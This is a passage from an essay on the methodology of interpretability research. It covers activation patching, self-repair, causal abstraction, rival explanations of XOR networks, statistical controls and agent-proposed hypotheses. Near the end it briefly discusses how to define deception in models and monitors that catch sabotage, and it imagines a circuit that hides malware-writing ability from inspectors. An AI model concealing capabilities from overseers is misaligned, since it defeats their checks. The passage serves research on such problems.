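size of the dictionary or the value of λ, change it and see which results hold. Training can also be restarted from scratch, as Gerasimov and colleagues did 96 times, whereas a person who has already seen a cat in the images that most activate a neuron can't look at them again without that idea in mind.

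The disadvantage is that one mistake can affect more of the results. Choosing the wrong concept for a probe affects only that probe, but a sparsity penalty that favours combinations over their parts, or separate points over a curve, can affect every entry in the dictionary, and the labels will still look sensible.

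## Can experiments on the network decide between rival explanations?

Someone who only observes a network can usually find a label that fits, because the same person writes the label and judges the fit. The standard answer to this problem is to intervene on the network, as Elazar and colleagues did when they deleted properties that probes had found in BERT. A claim about what a component does implies what should happen when someone changes it, and the result depends on the network's weights, not on what the researcher hoped to see. A wrong hypothesis should therefore eventually make a wrong prediction. But an experiment can only decide between hypotheses that predict different results, and some rivals predict the same result for every experiment that researchers normally run.

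### How GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used interventions to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the heads move information between words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and then turns these scores into probabilities. The right name has a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56.

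Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, removes any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. A simpler rule, "output the first name", would also give "Mary" here. Researchers can rule it out without examining the model's internals, by starting the sentence with "When John and Mary" instead. They have to intervene inside the model to learn which heads detect the repetition and which produce the answer.

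The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Many researchers use zero, but zero isn't always uninformative. Suppose a head outputs 11 when a name has occurred before and 9 when it hasn't, and later layers have learned to subtract 10. The subtraction normally leaves 1 or −1. Setting the head to zero leaves −10, which could disrupt the network's computation in many ways. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average.

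They also had to choose which sentences to average over. In the original sentences, one name always occurs twice, so this head's average would be 11. Replacing 11 with 11 would change nothing, and the head would seem useless. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to".

Activation patching uses the activations from one particular run instead of an average. For a single head, it goes like this:

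1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and record the head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with the recorded one.
4. Measure how far the difference between "Mary" and "John" has fallen.

A large fall suggests that the head carries information about which name to choose, but the head might affect the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with path patching, which sends the replacement only to a chosen destination, such as the model's final step, and keeps the other heads' outputs as they were in the original run.

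Three heads in the later layers had a large direct effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these heads attend to a name and copy it, so they called them name movers. They then checked the copying with a separate test that the hypothesis could easily have failed. They worked out what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in the head's output more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

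Working backwards from the name movers, Wang and colleagues used path patching and found heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John", and then heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. They also found two heads that make the correct name less likely, which the proposed algorithm gave no reason to expect. They speculate that these heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

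The finished circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues judged it by three criteria: it should do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). It did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest tests. It also leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The model could still do the task after losing any one of these layers except the first, but it couldn't do the task at all after losing all the layers after the first together.

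### Parts that make up for each other

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that don't normally supply the answer began to copy the name. These "backup name movers", as they called them, complicate any inference from ablation, because the researcher is no longer studying the mechanism that the intact model uses.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of one kind of sentence. They found that later components often compensated for part of the loss. If a head contributes 2 to a logit difference of 3.5, and removing it causes later components to add 1.5, the difference falls only to 3, and the head appears to be a quarter as important as it was. The amount of repair varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the later components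 added more than the head had contributed, so removing the head increased the logit difference and made the head look harmful.

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream to a standard size before a language model computes its final scores. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. Another part comes from small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds and cancel less when the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda call this Anti-Erasure.

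Experiments can also make a part look more important than it is, as biologists have found. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region that zebra finches use for singing. Suddenly silencing the region disrupted the birds' song at once, so it seemed indispensable. But when researchers destroyed it permanently, the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream. In both finches and language models, the effect of disabling one part depends on how the rest of the system reacts, so the size of that effect is a poor measure of what the part does.

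Specific predictions are better tests of an explanation. If an attention head copies names, then changing the name it attends to should raise the new name's score and leave the scores of other tokens mostly unchanged. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce that pattern.

### Is the head choosing a name, or which name?

Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the result of a patch also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the output. To see how the measure can matter, suppose only three tokens could come next and a researcher ablates a head that favours names in general. The logits below are invented.

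| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 49% |
| After ablation | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 12% |

The head is vital when its effect is measured by probability, but it has no effect on the difference between the two names. Both measurements are correct. The probability depends on whether the model outputs a name at all, while the difference depends only on how the model scores one name relative to the other. Researchers who report that a head "matters for the task" have to specify which measure they mean.

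Not every choice has such a clear rationale. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for a circuit's faithfulness change a great deal with seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. *Explanation Multiplicity* goes further and varies seven choices that a careful researcher could defend. According to its subtitle, the evidence for circuits doesn't survive these variations. When the researchers measured what the different circuits do, they found that the circuits weren't interchangeable, which suggests that they aren't just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

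### Swapping a variable

All these experiments test whether a component matters. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks from earlier work on causality, tests a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and says where each one is in the network. If the algorithm is right, changing a variable in the network should affect the output just as changing it in the algorithm does.

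Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a simple algorithm for the name task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second of the two names is repeated. If it is the second, the algorithm outputs the first name, and vice versa. Take these two sentences:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (second name repeated, so the answer is "Mary")
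- "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to" (first name repeated, so the answer is "Tom")

The researcher then runs the network on the sentence about Mary, but copies in the variable from the sentence about Anna. According to the algorithm, the first name has now been repeated, so the network should answer "John". This prediction is demanding because "John" is not the right answer to either sentence. If the researcher had instead copied the answer from the sentence about Anna, the network would have said "Tom".

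Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tried)

A score of 1 means that the network responded to every swap as the algorithm requires.

In a real network, the variable may not be in any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation that places the variable along one of the new axes. For each swap, a program rotates the activation, replaces the number on that axis, and rotates it back. It adjusts the rotation until the swaps work as well as possible.

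### Waking a dormant path

Swapping part of an activation can change the output as predicted, but for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the swap can cause this change by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

One example is a made-up review classifier with three neurons. Neuron 1 is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but its output weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 2, but its activation is zero on every review. Neuron 3 has the same activations as neuron 1 and an output weight of 1, so it alone determines the output.

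| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable review | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Favourable, with neurons 1 and 2 from the unfavourable review | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable, with only the sum of neurons 1 and 2 from the unfavourable review | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the researcher copies the sum of neurons 1 and 2, which is −1, and leaves the difference between them at 1. This replaces the activation along one direction, as distributed alignment search does. The output flips from 1 to −1 because the swap pushes neuron 2 to −1, a value it never has on a real review. The output would also flip if the direction carried the classification.

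The third row shows the mistake. If neurons 1 and 2 stored the verdict, replacing both completely should change it at least as reliably as replacing their sum. But replacing both doesn't change the verdict at all. Makelov and colleagues don't reject this kind of patching, but they argue that it needs further evidence like this.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

Even if every swap worked for the right reason, more than one explanation might pass the test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether the field's usual tests can single out an explanation in the same way.

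They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to list every possible circuit. Working from the bottom up, they first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Next they worked from the top down, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold their variables. Both formulas passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

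Some of these explanations probably differ very little. A circuit that works may still work with one more connection, and the two versions would count as separate explanations. Other differences matter more. For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit. Two of these labellings agree about the four hidden neurons, here called P, Q, R and S. R and S are in the second layer and depend on P and Q.

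| Inputs | P: "not both are 1" | Q: "neither is 1" | R: "Q, or not P" | S: "P or Q" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under one labelling, the output is the opposite of R, and S has no effect. Under the other, the output is 1 when S is 1 and R is 0. Both labellings give the correct output for every input, so nobody could choose between them by watching the network.

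Researchers could decide between the two labellings by copying the value of S from the run on 1 and 1, which is 0, into the run on 0 and 1. The output will stay at 1 if S contributes nothing and drop to 0 if S is needed. Inputs alone can't provide this test, because R and S are never both 0 in ordinary use. This is a good argument for interventions, though someone who cares only about the network's ordinary behaviour might reply that both labellings imply the same behaviour there.

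Swaps do narrow the choice. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on the second network, and only four passed every swap. Two of these put opposite labels on the same neurons. In the first, one neuron represents "at least one input is 1" and another "not both", and the output is 1 when both statements are true. In the second, the same neurons represent "neither" and "both", and the output is 1 when both statements are false. No swap can distinguish these two formulas, because any value of these neurons that counts as 1 in either formula counts as 0 in the other.

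The surviving explanations disagree about location, even if their formulas could fairly be called one explanation in two notations. Either of two neurons in the first layer can represent "at least one input is 1", and the two longer formulas include a second-layer neuron that the shorter ones don't mention. The experiments ruled out many explanations but left more than one.

Larger networks had more rival explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of bottom-up explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of top-down explanations from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one top-down explanation, and none had exactly one bottom-up explanation.

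These networks are tiny, and XOR is a very simple task. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should show why it would. It might disappear because language models learn many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four operations. A language model uses its neurons for a vast number of tasks, which may rule out many explanations, but it also has far more neurons, which may allow more.

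### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

An absurd algorithm for the name task shows how strange this is. It checks whether the sentence has an even or odd number of letters and stores the result in a variable. It then outputs the right name if the variable is correct and the wrong name if not. In normal use the variable is always correct, so the algorithm gives the right name. But if we copy the variable from an odd-length sentence into an even-length one, or vice versa, it gives the wrong name. Nobody seriously thinks a language model works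 this way, yet under some map between the algorithm and the network, a network that solves the task passes every swap.

The proof builds such a map roughly as follows. It assumes that no two sentences produce exactly the same activation, so each activation identifies its sentence. The map can then rewrite the activation as a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the sentence by itself, like a serial number. There are enough numbers for this because we could in principle list all possible sentences one after another, but there are too many real numbers for any such list. We choose one of the serial numbers as the algorithm's variable and use a look-up table to find whether the sentence it identifies has an even number of letters.

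A swap then combines a serial number from one sentence with those from another. No sentence produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activation that isn't already taken. We choose one that makes the network output the name the algorithm requires. The proof assumes that such activations exist for every possible answer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Every swap now succeeds, even though only the map counted the letters.

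This map is too large to write down, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether a program could learn something similar. They used small neural networks with reversible steps as maps, and tried to match the sensible algorithm for the name task to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Even when the models had random weights, the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The maps also found the algorithm, though less accurately, in the two smallest trained models, which never learned to do the task.

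Learned maps don't always produce a high score. In a separate task, the researchers tested an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of one of the inputs. Its score stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, which they attribute to the maps being too small. Still, the experiments with random weights show that a perfect score with a flexible map isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

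### Ways to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to forbid flexible maps. When only rotations were allowed, the scores in the largest Pythia model were low before training and rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But this remedy brings back a hypothesis, that networks store variables along straight directions. The hypothesis is false for some variables, such as the months, which language models arrange in a circle. It can also determine the findings. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, an algorithm's variables were easy to find with rotations in the early layers of a network but hard to find in the third. This difference disappeared with more flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues admit that they find the rotation results more believable but can't justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case, and point out that researchers never settled the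 similar debate about the size of probes.

Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron than its rival. There may also be no single simplest explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two simplest explanations, so any preference that respects that symmetry must rank them equally. What counts as simple also depends on the vocabulary used to write the explanations. Méloux and colleagues allowed "and", "or" and "not", but in a language that includes XOR as a basic operation, the shortest explanation of their network is a single symbol. Choosing a vocabulary therefore means deciding in advance which steps the network is likely to take.

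Stricter tests of the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out would require fewer assumptions. Méloux and colleagues note that causal abstraction originally required an explanation to account for all the network's states, while the usual swap tests check only the neurons the researcher picked. Someone who claims that a part of the network contributes nothing to the output should have to change that part and show that the output stays the same.

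Testing on new inputs is probably the best protection against the maps that Sutter and colleagues describe. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, the swaps mostly failed. A map that works like a look-up table has no entries for names it wasn't trained on. This test also depends on a modest hypothesis, because the researcher has to decide how the new inputs should differ from the old ones. The maps had worked perfectly well on new sentences with the old names. Changing the names is easy to defend, since an algorithm for finding a repeated name shouldn't depend on which name it is, and the swaps could have worked or failed. But testing on new inputs doesn't help with XOR, which has only four possible inputs.

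Some people don't think there has to be one right explanation. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, and both give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention a defence of this kind by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who answered the criticism of subspace patching partly by saying that its results still let people predict and control a model. Some questions can also be answered without choosing between explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models have the same explanation without finding out what it is.

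This position is reasonable if the purpose is clear. Someone who only wants to flip the XOR network's output can use any of the 159 placements. But a claim such as "this head copies the name" is about how the model works, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such a claim needs evidence that distinguishes it from rival explanations. It adds that even a practical test needs a null model.

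## What a mature science of interpretability would need

Here, a science is mature if its researchers share problems and standards, their results accumulate, and tests can show their claims to be wrong. Shared problems and standards characterize what Kuhn called normal science, but researchers can agree on bad standards, so the other two conditions matter too.

Interpretability does worst on shared standards. Williams and colleagues note that people often describe it as "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey and colleagues complained in January 2025 that the field had not agreed on a network that everyone would study and use to check each other's work, as biologists did with the fruit fly. Ideally, this network would be open to inspection, need little compute to run and be typical of other networks, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starts. Many groups study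 the same few cases, such as modular addition and GPT-2's choice between two names, but GPT-2 and the modular addition network each meet only some of these conditions.

Interpretability research has built on its earlier findings only some of the time. The discovery of the Pizza algorithm built directly on that of the Clock, and work on self-repair followed from the discovery of backup heads in GPT-2. But many researchers gave up neurons for autoencoders, and some have now gone back, without agreeing on what either line of work had established. Sharkey and colleagues also cite cases where different approaches to the same phenomenon produced different interpretations.

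Interpretability researchers have discredited many saliency maps, several probes for harm and at least one popular label for a neuron. But the label lasted six years, and the probes and maps often looked fine until someone ran a comparison that the original study could have included. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

### A dead salmon and 10,000 neurons

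In 2009 Bennett and two colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and if an analyst tests each one, random noise will make some look significant.

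Anyone who searches a large network runs the same risk. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a connection with some concept, and none of them has one. The researcher accepts a neuron if chance alone would produce such a strong result only once in 1,000 cases. The expected number of false hits is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the neurons vary independently, the chance of no false hits is about one in 22,000. Each of the ten false hits will look convincing on its own, and an inventive person can probably think of a reason for it.

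One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5 per cent, the researcher can divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 for 10,000 tests. That will exclude nearly all the flukes, but also real connections that are fairly weak. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the lenient threshold and test the hits again on new texts. If 30 neurons pass the first time, about ten of them are probably flukes, and each fluke has one chance in 1,000 of passing again. New texts don't help if they share a flaw with the old ones, such as every harmful request beginning with "How do I".

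Corrections like these assume that chance is the right comparison, and for neural networks it often isn't. *The Dead Salmons* describes a version of BERT with random weights, in which a probe could still predict better than chance whether a film review was favourable. Autoencoders and causal methods can also give plausible results for random networks. The proposed solution is to run the whole method again on *B* random versions of the network and calculate

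*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random versions, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random version does as well as the trained network, *p* rises to about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

One trial of this test compared BERT with 20 random versions. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer from the random versions. For parts of speech, the middle layers passed, although they beat the random versions by much less than they beat guessing. So the test can confirm a finding as well as reject one. The film review result is only weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, however, because one random network out of 20 scoring well by chance is enough to prevent a positive result.

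The test also takes a lot of computation when there are many neurons. Reaching the threshold of 0.000005 would take 199,999 random networks. Comparing the best neuron in the trained network with the best neuron in each random one takes much less computation. Every network then has the same 10,000 chances to produce a fluke, so there is only one comparison to make, and 99 random networks are enough for a threshold of 1 per cent.

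Which random network to use as a comparison depends on the claim. When the researchers tested whether a small Pythia model represents the location of places, they randomised its layers but kept the trained list of numbers for each word, since those lists already contain some geography. The last layers of the trained model still did better than this partly random network. If the researchers had randomised the lists too, they couldn't have credited the layers with a good result, because it could have come from the lists alone.

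*The Dead Salmons* calls doing better than a random network "a very low bar" and proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistician treats an estimate. They would first state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation would be the one with the lowest average error, but they would also report the others that do nearly as well, as a clinical trial reports a range for the size of a drug's effect. For example, the two labellings of the XOR network do equally well on questions about ordinary inputs, but not on questions about changing neuron S.

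People can object that the researcher still chooses the questions. The paper accepts this and says that a network has no single correct explanation. It argues that finding the best explanation is still an objective problem once those choices are fixed. Two teams that disagree can then see whether they asked different questions or got different answers to the same one. A more serious difficulty is the size of the range of explanations. Even tiny XOR networks had tens of thousands, and nobody can list all the good ones for a language model. Researchers might have to admit that the range is too wide to be of much use.

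### The Donkey Kong transistor

A finding can pass every statistical test and still explain very little. Researchers can test whether a method gives real explanations by trying it on something they already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know how they work together.

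"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) simulated a chip starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and then removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that only one of the games needed, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

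The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with it. A method for tracing influence between regions of the chip got some connections right and missed others. A search for common patterns of activity found the chip's clock signal and its signal for reading from or writing to memory. Even these correct findings revealed little about how the chip processes information.

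Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. They also suggest that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to find an adder by looking for one and controlling the inputs to one part of the chip. The second suggestion supports the top-down researchers, because a person who already suspects an adder can test for it by feeding in numbers and checking the totals, but may never think of addition if they only remove parts.

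Engineers divided the chip into modules with clear jobs, so we shouldn't expect networks to behave just like it. Interpretability researchers also have methods that Jonas and Kording didn't try, such as swapping a variable between two runs. Neural networks that contain a known algorithm provide a closer test of interpretability methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to make such a network. Researchers can translate a short program directly into weights, or choose an algorithm and train a network to follow it. In the second method, they swap variables during training and adjust the weights until the output changes as the algorithm requires. Conmy and colleagues used a model with a known algorithm to check a tool for finding circuits. Sharkey and colleagues also list benchmarks for single steps of the work, such as dividing a network into parts or describing what a part does.

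It is hard to make a test network realistic and also be certain which algorithm it uses. If researchers train a network in the normal way, they can't be sure it has learned the algorithm they expected. They can force it to use a particular algorithm, but then it may lack the things that make ordinary networks hard to explain, such as backup heads and messy rules of thumb. A low score on networks built this way is therefore more informative than a high one. If a method can't find a ten-line program in the weights, there is little reason to trust it on a chatbot, but if it succeeds, that may only be because the network is so simple.

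One compromise would be to use trained networks that researchers now understand well. A benchmark could contain 50 modular addition networks, some using the Clock algorithm and some the Pizza algorithm, and a method would have to sort them without labels. The answers would be slightly less certain than for a translated program, but the networks would have learned their algorithms in training. However, Sharkey and colleagues worry that working on small networks rewards methods that fail on the large models that matter for safety.

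### From a finding to a mechanism

Researchers with a reliable result still have to decide what they can conclude from it. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for this, with a preliminary one that applies to all the others:

0. Ask how much the result depends on the way it was measured.
1. Treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that the network represents from information that it uses.
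3. Distinguish the fact that a component matters from what it does.
4. Find out how the components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same under different conditions, and reconsider the unit of explanation in the light of it.

Finding out how components depend on one another usually takes several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in neurons on both sides of the brain predicted what the mice would do. Each side might have maintained its own activity, or the two might have relied on each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its usual course. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. It seems that either side can maintain the plan and help to restore the other, which nobody could have learned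 from silencing one side alone. Researchers could use the same design to study GPT-2's name movers and their backups, ablating each group separately and then both together.

Researchers who look for what stays the same may find that they chose the wrong unit of analysis. In 2024 Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that the algorithms of several circuits in language models stayed fairly consistent during training and across models of different sizes, even when different components carried them out. A description of the algorithm would still apply after a catalogue of those components had gone out of date.

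But a vague enough description makes it easy to find something that never changes. "It predicts the next word" is true of every ordinary language model, and "It places the numbers on a circle" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza. A useful invariant must therefore also rule something out. The principles also don't specify how much evidence is enough. Hu and colleagues intend researchers to apply them repeatedly, so someone can always ask for another round. Still, the principles could help results accumulate, because the next group knows where to start if a paper states that a head affects the answer but that its role is unknown.

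### What theory could supply

Physicists can often predict an experiment's result because they have a theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is beginning to emerge. They hope it will relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology. For now, they write, mechanistic interpretability is "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

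One of their examples is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step of training. The best learning rate normally falls as networks get wider, so engineers would have to search for it again with every larger model. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Interpretability has produced few predictions as precise and useful as this.

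Simon and colleagues want theoretical work on four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that features are directions, that features and circuits are located in particular parts of the network, that each one is active or relevant on only a few inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. Researchers often choose a method that relies on some of these assumptions and find out later whether it suited the network. A theory might predict when training will produce straight directions and when it will produce curves, like the circle of months. It might also predict from a network's design whether it will learn the Clock or the Pizza. When several explanations pass every swap, such predictions would give researchers a reason to prefer one of them without relying on further inspection of the network.

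However, Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of this kind will be too low-level to explain what features mean. They point out that nobody can write down a formula for telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. They also list defining "feature" precisely as an open problem, and expect the theory to take considerable time to reach large language models. There is some evidence that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, which would make a general theory easier to develop, but recent work found that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

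Interpretability doesn't have to wait for a theory. Steam engines came before thermodynamics and gave physicists something to explain. Similarly, the discovery of waves in a network trained on modular addition has already led theorists to study why training produces them.

### Agreeing on what deception is

Mathematics can't settle what counts as deception, so Williams and colleagues turn to philosophy. On a standard view, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Lying means asserting something false that you don't believe. A footballer who feints to the left deceives without lying, and an actor who says false things on stage does neither. If researchers label role-playing as deception, as some have, their probe may learn to detect acting instead of deception.

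Both definitions are difficult to apply to language models, because it's controversial whether models have beliefs or intentions. If we left these out and called a model deceptive when its answers regularly mislead people, we wouldn't need to look inside the model. Researchers who want to find deception in activations need some internal state to look for, even if it is only a rough equivalent of a belief.

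Arguments about such concepts have already improved experiments. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described this as extracting a model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes didn't generalise well, and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then made new datasets and intervened on the model's representation of truth to see whether it affected the model's answers. Similarly, early studies of introspection checked only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. The philosopher Long pointed out that a model could get these right from its general knowledge of similar models. He and other researchers then devised a stricter test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does.

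Even a clear definition may group together things that people want to treat differently. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information, only one of which is an obvious candidate for removal. That circuit hides from inspectors that the model can write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third gives no diagnosis to someone with chest pain but tells them to seek emergency care.

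Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating only one of these as real. This view is reasonable, but someone could use it to explain away any disagreement between two autoencoders as a difference in perspective. Two explanations are rivals, and not just different perspectives, if they imply conflicting answers to the same question. For example, if one implies that switching off a component will stop the model from refusing requests and the other implies that it won't, we can run an experiment to decide between them.

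Researchers don't have to agree on their concepts before they start. Biologists mapped the genes of fruit flies long before anyone knew what genes were made of, and they improved their concept of a gene as the results came in.

### Is it enough that it works?

A company that only wants its models to be safe may wonder whether it needs a mature science. Sharkey and colleagues count practical success as one way to test an explanation. Their highest standard is a fair comparison with other methods on realistic tasks not chosen to suit the method, and they say such comparisons are still uncommon. Google DeepMind's pragmatists have centred their programme on practical tests.

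Medicine offers some support for this approach. A trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Likewise, if a monitor catches more sabotage than reading the model's transcripts does, its users don't have to decide whether the model intended any harm. Researchers can therefore judge a method by its usefulness without a theory of how it works and, to some extent, without agreed concepts. But they still need controls, like the placebo in a drug trial. Someone who changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations should check what a random edit of the same size does.

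A method can also work for a reason its users have misunderstood. Victorian engineers built London's sewers when many people blamed cholera on foul air. The sewers reduced cholera by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. The same mistaken belief had earlier encouraged officials to flush sewage into the Thames, the source of much of that water. Similarly, a successful edit to a model may depend on a pathway the model never normally uses, and the researcher's mistaken explanation may then lead them to choose the next edit badly.

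This matters most in situations that no trial has covered, which is part of Gao's case for ambitious research. People may come to trust a monitor that has caught a thousand ordinary mistakes, but a model's first opportunity to do serious harm may be very different from any of them.

### When AI agents propose the hypotheses

Sharkey and colleagues think researchers have often failed to test their hypotheses properly because testing takes so much time and effort. AI agents could make it much faster and easier. Goodfire already uses them to describe neurons and run experiments, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats automated interpretability as one of six main approaches in the field.

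Cheap hypotheses make the dead salmon's problem worse. Suppose an agent tries 200 descriptions of each neuron and reports the first one that passes a test, and that each wrong description has one chance in 1,000 of passing. If the attempts are independent and all the descriptions are wrong, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

For 10,000 neurons, that makes about 1,800 false descriptions, compared with ten if the agent had tried only one description of each. A reader who saw only the successful descriptions couldn't know this. Agents should therefore record every attempt, and the final test should use data they haven't seen.

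Agents also bring their own assumptions. They learned from human writing, including papers that describe neuron 4e:55 as detecting cats and cars. An agent that has to describe a neuron in a short English sentence will tend to look for things that have short English names. Agreement on a label among ten copies of the same agent is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten laboratories, because the copies probably share the same blind spots.

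Unlike people, AI agents can start again with no memory of what they have just seen. One agent could propose a label, a second could look for examples that break it, and a third could use it to predict the neuron's activations without knowing how the label was chosen. Researchers could also copy Chadwick's trick with the flashes by secretly including neurons from an untrained network. If the agents described these neurons as confidently as the rest, their other descriptions would deserve little trust.

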